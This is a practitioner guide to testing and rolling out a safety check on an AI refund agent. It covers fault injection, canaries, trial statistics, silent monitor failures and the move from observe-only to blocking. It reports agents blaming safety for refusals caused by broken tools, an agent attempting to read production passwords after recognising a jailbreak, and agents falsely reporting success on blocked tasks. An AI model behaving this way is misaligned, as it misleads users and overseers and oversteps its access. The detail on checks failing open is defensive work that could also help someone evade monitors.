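The agent's own explanation for a refusal can't replace a test of the permitted refund. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) investigates agents that cite safety as the reason for a refusal when the real cause is a faulty tool. The researchers made 30 harmless requests and replaced the tools' results with empty or incomplete ones that still carried the HTTP code for success. If the refund agent replies that it can't help "for safety reasons", the order lookup may have returned nothing.

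Vendors' tests often cover less than the assembled system. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* includes a quickstart that tests the product using only built-in detectors, with no calls to a language model. This is a sensible first step, but it can't show whether a detector's verdict would stop a refund, because the test includes no agent.

### Prepare the test copy

The shop should run the tests on a copy of the agent that uses the provider's test mode, after confirming that no real money leaves the account. Most tests should submit the tool call directly, because a model asked to make it may decline the forbidden refund by itself, leaving the safeguard nothing to check. The shop should also test some full conversations, but record those where the model never calls the tool as "not attempted" rather than as passes.

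The shop should check the provider's statement a few seconds after each call and again the next morning, because the overnight retry job might pay a refund that the agent refused the day before.

### The test matrix

Several of the tests use fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. Tests of agents often do this by breaking the agent's tools. *AgentCheck* (2026), for instance, has 12 types of tool fault, including timeouts, changed data formats and empty results, with 120 example scenarios. Its pass criteria are based on the agent's response, such as acknowledging a timeout and not making up a result. The shop can inject similar faults into its safeguard, with the refund as the pass condition.

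The expected results below come from the refund check's contract, which requires the program to wait up to 500 ms for a verdict and queue the refund if none arrives by then.

| Test | Expected result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted refund, check working | One refund of £1.02 | No refund: the copy can't pay anybody, or the check blocks everything. The other "no refund" results mean nothing until this works. |
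| Forbidden refund, check working | No refund; the case goes to staff | A refund: the check missed the request, nothing enforces the verdict, or the payment doesn't wait for it. |
| Forbidden refund, check removed | One refund of £1.01 | No refund: something else stopped it, so the check may not have earned its pass in the test above. |
| Both refunds, check disconnected | No refunds; both go into the queue | A refund: the check fails open. A refusal: the program treats "not run" as "flagged". |
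| Both refunds, check answers "allowed" after 2 seconds | No refunds; both go into the queue after 500 ms | A refund within 500 ms: the payment doesn't wait. A refund after 2 seconds: the time limit doesn't work, or the program accepts late answers. |
| Both refunds, check returns malformed output | No refunds; both go into the queue | A refund: the program pays unless it recognises a refusal. |
| All of the above, with streaming on | The same results | A different result: the program acts on a streamed tool call too early, or handles failures differently when it streams. |
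| Forbidden refund, observe-only mode | One refund of £1.01 and a "flagged" record | No refund: the mode blocks. No record: the trial is collecting no data. |
| Both refunds, observe-only mode, check disconnected | Both refunds and two "not run" records | No refunds: a broken trial can stop the whole service. "Allowed" records: outages will look like clean traffic. |

Expected results may differ between products. In Claude Code, for example, a command should run when a hook's script is missing, unless a developer has set the hook to fail closed.

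To remove the check, the shop can have `issue_refund` pay directly in the test copy. If the forbidden refund still doesn't appear, another rule may have stopped it, such as the payment service's own check of who owns the order. Two layers of protection are good for the shop, but it should switch off the second in the copy to find out whether the first works. *Safe by Accident* (2026) applies the same idea to code written by language models. The researchers crash the code, run it again and examine what it leaves behind, using two configurations that differ only in one guarantee from a software library. Comparing the results shows whether the code passed on its own or because of the library.

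If the forbidden refund goes through while the check is working, the shop can find the faulty part by forcing the verdict to "flagged". If the refund still goes through, the program isn't enforcing verdicts in time. If the refund is blocked, the check either didn't flag the original request or never received it. Anthropic similarly suggests testing a Claude Code hook that calls a separate policy script by making the script exit with code 2 and then triggering a matching tool call.

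The shop can automate the fault tests with a stand-in for the vendor's server:

```python
faults = {
    "disconnected": lambda: vendor.refuse_connections(),
    "too slow": lambda: vendor.reply("allowed", after=2.0),
    "empty": lambda: vendor.reply(""),
    "wrong format": lambda: vendor.reply({"allowed": False}),
}

for name, start_fault in faults.items():
    order = create_test_order(amount_pence=102)
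    start_fault()
    call_tool("issue_refund", order)
    sleep(5)
    assert provider_refunds(order) == [], name
    assert order in refund_queue(), name
```

The first `assert` line looks up refunds at the payment provider, so the test fails if money moves, even when the program reports an error. The test waits five seconds in case a late "allowed" causes a payment.

The stand-in server has to produce the faults. If a developer instead replaced the function `refund_check` with a slow version, that version might ignore the 500 ms limit, and the test would not cover the code that enforces it.

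The last fault in the list is a refusal in an unexpected format. A Python program that tests only `if answer:` would pay the refund, because Python treats any non-empty dictionary as true, including `{"allowed": False}`.

Established products have had such faults too. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for adding checks to AI applications. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 stopped counting a check as passed when it couldn't parse certain replies. That version also made output checks on streamed replies fail closed, and fixed an interface that silently returned a pass when the requested checks couldn't run on the messages it received.

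After the fault tests, the shop should reconnect the check and let the queue run. The permitted refund should appear exactly once, and the forbidden one should not appear. Two payments for one order could mean the program accepted a late "allowed" response and the queue then paid again.

### Repeat the tests on every path

The shop should send the forbidden refund along every path in its coverage table, including those that the check is known to miss. For store credit, the test should pass under the current contract if the customer receives the credit. Recording this keeps the gap visible, and the test will fail when somebody closes it, which is a reminder to update the contract. A member of staff has to test refunds on the provider's website by hand, in test mode.

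Streaming needs extra tests because the output check may inspect the reply in pieces. One NVIDIA streaming setup collects text in a buffer and starts the analysis only when the buffer reaches a set size. The shop should therefore put a forbidden phrase at the start of a long reply, across the boundary between two pieces, and in the last few words. It should also put the phrase in a reply too short to fill the buffer. The test should record everything the customer's browser receives, not just what stays on the screen.

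The observe-only tests are easy to skip because they pass only when a forbidden refund goes through. If the refund doesn't go through, the system is already turning away customers during what was meant to be a trial, and the shop may not find out until they complain.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Some faults in the matrix show up on the first trial. If nobody has connected the check to the store-credit tool, every canary on that path will get through. Other faults are intermittent, such as a check that is sometimes too slow or a model that misses certain wordings, so the shop needs many trials to estimate how often they occur.

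Suppose the safeguard misses a share *p* of forbidden requests. The chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials and no misses, the bound is about 1%. A safeguard that missed 1% of such requests would have no misses in 300 trials only 4.9% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049.

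The table converts the bound into refunds, assuming that the shop receives ten forbidden requests a day.

| Clean trials | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound | Missed requests a year at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 945 |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 347 |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 108 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 36 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 4 |

The rule applies only if there are no misses. With one miss in 300 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. If the shop then fixes the fault, it has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

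The trials also have to be independent. If the check always gives the same answer to the same message, sending that message 300 times amounts to one trial. Sending 300 different messages in one quiet minute tests recognition better, but it barely tests timeouts, because the same server handles them all under the same load. The shop should vary the wording, language, order type and time of day.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. In the shop, a test that checks only the log might find no misses even though refunds are going out.

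The bound is also weaker for any subset of the sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule can apply to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If 30 of the shop's 300 messages are in Japanese, the clean run supports a bound of 1% for that mix of languages, but only 10% for Japanese.

Above all, the bound applies only to inputs like those tested, and a dishonest customer won't choose requests at random from the shop's test set. Even at a miss rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts.

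### Monitor-validity failures

A clean run can also go out of date without any change to the safeguard. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, studied checks that remain configured and running even though the evidence they need no longer reaches them, or their verdict no longer reaches the code that should act on it. For example, a framework update might move a customer's text from the `messages` field to `input`. A check that still reads `messages` would find nothing wrong, and the application would work normally.

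Liao looked for such faults in public repairs to AI frameworks, comparing the version just before each repair with the repaired version. Each comparison used what Liao calls a "canary contract", which specifies five things:

1. the two versions
2. the safety boundary that should already have applied in the earlier version
3. where to place the canary
4. a test of whether the check receives the canary
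5. a test of whether the intended action follows, such as a block

The canary can be as simple as the name of a forbidden tool or a made-up password, because the aim is to trace a path through the software, not to fool a detector. It has to appear only in the part that the repair changed, because the check might otherwise find it in an older field and miss the fault.

Liao counted a case only if the check in the earlier version ran but missed the canary or failed to act on it, and the repaired version corrected this. Liao excluded crashes and checks that failed closed. The search found 18 cases in 11 groups of projects, with code in Python, TypeScript, Java and C#. Liao sorted them by the first link that broke.

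| Type | Cases | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 5 | The evidence was attached to a different object from the one the check used | In Invariant, a check matched a forbidden tool call inside a message, but a marker it needed was only on the outer message, so it discarded the match |
| Adapter | 5 | The check found a problem, but nothing turned the finding into an action | The text-pattern check in NeMo Guardrails |
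| Authority | 4 | Two fields described the same event, and the check relied on the wrong one | A tool call is in structured data while the text field looks harmless |
| Surface | 4 | The framework had a type of content or route that the check didn't inspect | Images, or text that arrives as a stream |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected enforcement, for instance by letting content through or letting a tool run past a point where it should have paused. In three cases, it kept evidence from an evaluator or a safety prompt, and in one it affected only monitoring data.

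In the NeMo Guardrails case, a check compared a model's reply with forbidden text patterns and correctly returned `is_match=true`, but the framework let the reply through. The code lacked an "output mapping", a small function that converts a check's result into a decision to block. The repaired version added the mapping and blocked the same canary.

NVIDIA's documentation suggests why the missing function had this effect. According to *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, the default rule for a check without its own mapping was to block `False` and numbers below 0.5, and allow everything else. The result described in *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions* is a structure with three fields, neither a boolean nor a number, so the default rule would have allowed it whether or not a pattern matched. The rule would also have allowed high-risk content if a developer's own check had no mapping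 and returned a risk score such as 0.95.

Liao also compared the full canary contracts with simpler tests on five of the cases. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five. Testing only whether the check received the evidence wasn't enough for NeMo Guardrails or for a case in another framework, Haystack, where the fault came after detection.

Liao's counts can't show how common these faults are. Liao found the cases through a targeted search, which included 195 public references chosen because they looked relevant, and favoured cases that were easy to reproduce. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed case. In a later search of 300 recent proposals, under rules fixed in advance, Liao confirmed one more case, and three were still under investigation. Faults that nobody has noticed and repaired are missing from the study.

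The comparison also covers only the versions before and after a repair. Liao found no case with evidence of the full sequence of a check working, an update breaking it and a repair restoring it. Eight of the 18 cases involved a new type of content or route that the safeguard did not yet cover. The study therefore shows that a running check can be disconnected from its evidence or its effect, but not how often an update disconnects a check that used to work.

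### When to retest

The shop already plans to run its contract tests every night and after any change to the check. Liao's cases give it reasons to retest after other changes too, even if nobody has touched the safeguard:

- *An upgrade of the agent framework or gateway.* The shop should run the matrix on the current version and the new one before it switches, and find the reason for any difference. It should also fix the version in its settings, so that an upgrade can't happen unnoticed.
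- *A change in how the check returns its verdict.* Force a "flagged" verdict and confirm that no refund appears.
- *A new agent or a new source of customer data.* Make two fields disagree. If the text mentions a refund of £1 but the tool call contains £4,000, the check should act on the £4,000.
- *A new tool, route or type of content.* Put the canary only there. If the forbidden request is also in the customer's message, the input check may stop it, and the test will pass even if the new tool has no check.
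- *A change to a rule or limit.* One of Liao's cases in LiteLLM involved policy updates held in memory. If the shop lowers its limit from £100 to £50, it should try a refund of £75 before anybody restarts the program.

NeMo Guardrails had such an upgrade in version 0.24.0, which removed output mappings. A check now has to return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the content. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* explains that the software no longer infers a decision from a boolean or a number. This removes the ambiguity behind the missed text pattern, but it can affect checks that relied on the old rule. A check with its own mapping produces an error after the upgrade, so somebody will notice. A check that only returned `False` to block content has no mapping to trigger that error, so its owner should send it a canary.

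### How common such tests are

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub. The researchers searched each project's code, tests, settings and documentation for ways the agent could act, safeguards on those actions, and tests. They used automated searches and language models to help find candidates, then checked the candidates by hand.

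| Type of test | Projects that contain it |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Tests related to security or safety | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team exercises | 78 (49.7%) |
| Tests with prompt injection, jailbreaks or other attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

Safeguards were more common than tests of them. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation. Of the projects that the researchers considered exposed to attacks through instructions in untrusted content, 97.8% had no test that used such an attack.

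Some projects do test a boundary closely. Browser Use, which lets an agent operate a web browser, has tests that check whether it blocks prohibited sites even when someone adds login text to the web address to get around the block. Dai and colleagues recommend that every route to a powerful action have a test that fails when somebody removes the required check.

The figures are counts of what is in each project's public files and do not show whether the tests pass or would detect a fault. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they initially agreed. The sample contains many coding and browser agents, and companies may run other tests privately. The study also does not report how many projects test what happens when a safeguard times out or returns malformed output.

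## Move from observing to blocking

A refund check can pass every test in the matrix and still refuse too many honest customers once it handles real requests. An observe-only period measures how often this would happen before the check starts blocking refunds. Dishonest refunds still go through during that period, so it should last only as long as the measurement takes.

### What to record

For each refund request, the shop should keep:

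- *The verdict*, with "flagged" for anything that blocking would have stopped. API7 records such a case as `would_block`, or as `would_mask` if enforcement would have hidden part of the text.
- *"Not run"*, with the reason.
- *The delay* between the call to the check and its verdict.
- *The versions* of the check, the agent's model and the agent's instructions.
- *A reviewer's judgement* on each flagged request: was it dishonest, or a false alarm?

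The number of flagged requests can overstate how many outcomes blocking would change. AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, can evaluate a new policy on live traffic alongside existing ones. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* distinguishes "matches", where the new policy applied to a request, from "decision flips", where it would have changed the outcome. If an existing rule already denies refunds above £500, a new rule that also catches them adds matches but no flips. AgentCore tests each new policy separately, so if two policies would change the outcome of the same 50 requests, it counts 50 flips for each, although enforcing both would block only 50 requests in total.

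AWS treats a flip count that stays at zero as a sign that enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. But the count also stays at zero if traffic never reaches the policy, so the shop should send a canary before relying on that count.

The delay recorded in monitor mode may be too low. According to *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* (Lin, 2026), a guide to API7's gateway, the gateway holds back a streamed reply when an output guardrail can block it, but forwards the stream at once in monitor mode. Customers will therefore not notice the wait until blocking starts. The shop can measure it beforehand by turning on blocking in its test copy.

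### Write the decision rule before the trial

Lin recommends exit criteria for monitor mode, including a representative sample from each application, a reviewed false-alarm rate and an owner for every expected exception. The team has to supply the numbers, and it should do so before it has seen any results. Afterwards, almost any result can look like a reason to collect more data. The shop's rule for a 14-day trial might be:

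| Measure | Start blocking if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Honest requests flagged | At most 0.2%, or 10 a day | Narrow the rule and repeat the trial once |
| Checks not run | Below 0.5% overall and below 2% in every hour | Fix the connection or change the vendor |
| Delay | 99% of verdicts arrive within 500 ms | Use a faster check |
| Canaries | The check flags all of them, on every path it should cover | Fix the coverage |

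The system receives 70,000 requests in fourteen days. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce 140 false alarms, few enough for one person to read. The 95% confidence interval for that rate would be about 0.17% to 0.23%.

The trial is much worse at measuring misses, because nobody reviews the requests that the check allowed. If ten of the shop's 5,000 daily requests are forbidden, a random sample of 500 unflagged requests would contain at most one of them on average. To find misses, the shop has to rely on its canary tests and on frauds that are discovered later.

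If the check returns a score, the trial can also help set the threshold. AWS suggests starting with a plausible value, such as 0.7, and studying the scores from days or weeks of traffic. In its example, a single command then lowers the threshold to 0.65 and starts enforcement. A team that copies this should first read the requests that scored between 0.65 and 0.7, since the trial never counted them as matches. It should also confirm that it has their scores, because AWS describes the score metric as covering every request in one place and requests that matched in another.

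### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the retailer with 100,000 refund requests a day tries a check that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 100 of the day's requests are harmful, the check flags 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about one in twelve, are correct.

In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), *s* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

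share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With a base rate this low, the false-alarm rate *f* matters far more than the catch rate *s*. Even if a check caught all 100 harmful requests, only 9% of its flags would be correct. The table keeps the catch rate at 90% and varies the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless requests flagged | Flags a day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,089 | 8% |
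| 0.1% | 190 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

Published results can look better because harmful cases are more common in the test sets than in real use. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of detectors for rogue agents, the best detector caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. About 60% of its alerts were correct, because 8.1% of the runs in the test set were rogue. At the retailer's base rate of 0.1%, less than 2% of its alerts would be correct. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic for some products. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, on violations by agents. It wrongly flagged 9% to 10% of permitted actions and missed 15% of violations in one test set and 46% in another.

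These figures give a team a strong reason to leave the check in monitor mode. If the team turns on blocking, the check will refuse 999 honest customers on the first day, and complaints will arrive at once. The 90 dishonest refunds cost the retailer £3,600 a day at £40 each, but nobody complains about them. Blocking may even be the wrong choice, since it loses money if each wrongful refusal costs the retailer more than £3.60. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for local language settings, reports that in its own deployment false alarms can substantially harm users' experience and raise maintenance costs. But if the team merely postpones the decision, the check stays in monitor mode and colleagues may come to count it as protection. Lin warns against leaving a critical policy in that mode just "because a dashboard shows activity".

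### How to get fewer false alarms

The retailer can narrow the rule so that the check blocks only requests for more than £100. Suppose there are 5,000 of these, including 60 of the 100 harmful requests. The check would catch 54 harmful requests and wrongly stop about 49 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags would now be right. The other 40 harmful requests would go through, but each would be for £100 or less.

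**A second check for flagged items can help reduce false alarms.** Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier instead of asking the developer to approve each action. gu-log (2026), summarising Anthropic's evaluation, reports that the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full pipeline wrongly flagged only 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

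**Asking a person** to review all 1,089 flags would take 54 hours a day at three minutes each, while the 103 from the narrower rule would take about five. Reviewers also need to stay alert when most of what they read is harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's research, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fraud reviewers have a different job from developers who want to get on with their work, but the retailer should still put canaries in the review queue to check whether reviewers catch them.

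**Blocking can be limited to actions that nobody can undo.** According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The retailer could likewise block payments to a bank card and only record flags on order lookups.

Even with these remedies, someone still needs to review a sample of the blocks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer whose team found a denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. Without knowing how many of the denials were right, a reader can't tell whether the classifier is useful or often interrupts harmless work.

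### Does enforcement change what agents attempt?

An observe-only trial is useful for planning only if the agent behaves much the same once blocking starts. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested part of this assumption by comparing agents under no monitoring, silent observation, and enforcement that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from tool results.

The agents ran on three American models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three Chinese ones (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). Newer models have since replaced all six. The agents worked in six fields, including finance, law and school administration. Each field had seven scenarios with pressure to do something forbidden and two with legitimate requests. The researchers also varied the agent's instructions and the wording of the request, and repeated each combination three times, which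 produced 17,420 usable runs. The tools were mock-ups, and fixed rules determined which calls were forbidden.

The main measure was the share of runs in which the agent attempted no forbidden call. With neutral instructions and all three modes pooled, this was 80% for Claude and between 21% and 33% for the other five. Silent observation, which the model can't detect, changed no model's share by more than 2.7 percentage points, as expected. Enforcement changed no model's share by more than 4.5 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only effects of 10 to 13 points or more, so enforcement may have had a smaller effect.

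Enforcement did reduce the share of runs in which an agent made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data. The share fell for every model, with drops ranging from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM.

This study supports using a log from an observe-only period as a fair guide to how often an agent will make its *first* forbidden attempt once blocking starts. It doesn't show that agents ignore blocking. The model learned about enforcement only when the system denied a call, and by then the run already counted as one with a forbidden attempt, so the design could hardly have shown a deterrent effect within a run.

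In one run, an agent made the integrator's mistake. Claude identified the request in its written reasoning as a jailbreak, an attempt to talk it out of its rules. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and tried to read four production passwords and keys. The calls failed because enforcement was on, but they would have succeeded in an observe-only mode.

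The study also shows that a trial's false-alarm rate can go out of date when the agent's instructions change. On legitimate requests, agents with neutral instructions triggered the rules in 1.8% of runs, compared with 7.7% for agents told to use their tools proactively. If the shop rewrites its agent's instructions after the trial, it should measure the rate again.

### What happens after a block

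*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025), AWS's launch announcement for detect mode, calls the mode a "preview of the expected results". The preview covers events only up to the first block, because in observe-only mode the flagged refund goes through and the conversation moves on. The log therefore contains no refusals and no reactions to them. Ray's proof about ungated records, described earlier, means that more data of the same kind can't always fill this gap.

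Agents often retry blocked actions. In *LEANGUARD*, agents that received a bare refusal made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions, or about 1.6 calls per action. When the guard explained which rule the call had broken, agents made 719 blocked calls for 526 actions. The explanation also helped agents meet the missing requirement and complete 9.1% of denied actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. *AgentLTL* (2026), a study of whether agents follow required procedures, used a stricter measure and found less repetition. Even for the type of rule with the highest rate, models repeated the same call on the next turn after only 4.08% of warnings. Blocking with a warning still added about six tool calls for one model and ten for another.

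Retries add load and distort the count of blocked calls. At LEANGUARD's rate for bare refusals, the retailer's 1,089 flags would become about 1,700 blocked calls. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on another checker for agents, therefore counts verdicts on attempts separately from actions that took place. Each retry also gives a harmful request another chance to get past the check.

What an agent does after a block can matter more than the block itself. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, ran agents with AttriGuard, a guardrail against instructions planted in tool results. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine legitimate calls, and the user got the authorised result in none of those runs. In the version they tested, a block could also switch off the next check, a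 fault that an observe-only log could not have revealed. Of 168 sensitive calls, 18 ran without the usual inspection, each straight after an intervention that had left the tool results empty.

Blocking may also disrupt the agent's work less than you would expect from the log. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case where enforcement raised task success, because the blocked action would have silently corrupted data that the agent needed later.

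An observe-only trial can't meaningfully test some rules. Suppose the shop wants customers to press "confirm" before a refund. Until the rule is in force there is no button, so every refund in the log breaks the rule. LEANGUARD had to leave customer consent out of the count for this reason when replaying unguarded runs. In the guarded runs, missing confirmations accounted for 338 of the 1,702 stopped calls.

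Cartagena and Teixeira add a preliminary observation that after a denial, some models stop, some try other tools, and some report success on the blocked task. A refund agent that reported success would tell customers their money was on its way. The shop can find out whether its agent does this only by blocking some real requests.

### Make the switch

Lin advises starting with the smallest useful scope. The shop could turn on blocking for a random 5% of customers and have the check only observe for the rest. It should split the groups by customer, not by request, because otherwise a customer whose refund is refused could try again and land in the other group. About 250 requests a day would be subject to blocking, and at the 0.2% limit the check would wrongly stop one every two days. The shop can then compare the two groups on retries, complaints, waiting time and completed refunds. Blocking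 for so few customers will catch few frauds, so the purpose of this step is to find side effects.

The shop should also decide in advance what would make it turn blocking off again, such as three wrongful refusals in a day. AWS lets a team move an enforced policy back to log-only mode without deleting it. Like the original trial, this new observation period needs an end date.

**Give every observe-only setting an owner and an end date.** These can go in the same file as the mode:

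```yaml
on_flagged: record_only
observe_owner: payments-team
observe_until: 2027-01-15
```

When the trial's end date passes, a nightly test should fail until the owner turns on blocking, removes the check or records a reason for a new date. The program shouldn't start blocking on its own, because the trial may have shown that the check is bad.

**Confirming that a policy blocks actions requires checking the running engine's mode as well as the policy's.** In AgentCore, both a single policy and the whole policy engine can be in log-only mode, and the engine's setting takes precedence. AWS's sample list includes a policy called `RefundLimit` with the enforcement mode `ACTIVE`. If the engine is connected to the gateway in log-only mode, that policy stops no refunds, but the list looks the same. Another policy in the list has the enforcement mode `LOG_ONLY` and the status `ACTIVE`, so a hurried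 reader could mistake the status for the mode. AWS also offers a dashboard that shows each engine's enforcement mode and its number of allow and deny decisions. A "deny" there is a blocked action only if the engine is enforcing.

A status page for the refund check should therefore combine all the settings that apply, as reported by the running program, with the result of the latest canary. For example, "Blocking; test refund stopped at 09:00" is much harder to misread than "ACTIVE".

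**The shop should raise an alert when the share of refunds without a completed check increases.** It should measure this share over minutes, because a short outage barely changes the daily figure, and include refunds that appear only on the payment provider's statement. AgentCore has a metric for incomplete log-only evaluations, which AWS suggests using for an alarm. In API7's metrics, a check that fails closed has the result "blocked", the same as a real match, so the alert also has to use the separate error field.

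### Checks that should keep observing

Some checks are worth running for years even if they never block anything. When only one in twelve of a detector's flags is correct, a single flag is a poor reason to refuse a customer. A sudden rise from 1,089 flags a day to 3,000 is still a good reason to investigate, so the retailer needs somebody to watch the daily count, though nobody has to read each flag.

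An observe-only check is also harder for attackers to study. When a blocking check refuses a request, a dishonest customer learns that the wording failed, and after enough attempts they may find wording that works. An observe-only check gives them no such feedback, so it may still detect fraud that gets past the blocking check. The shop can use those findings to review accounts or recover money later.

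Observing also suits a new version of a check that runs beside the current one, and actions that are easy to reverse. If the agent wrongly changes a delivery note, staff can correct it, and refusals might annoy more customers than the errors would.

A safeguard that only ever observes still costs money and stores data about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The shop should keep one only if a named person uses its findings, and should review that decision once a year. The contract should list the effect of a "flagged" verdict as "record only".
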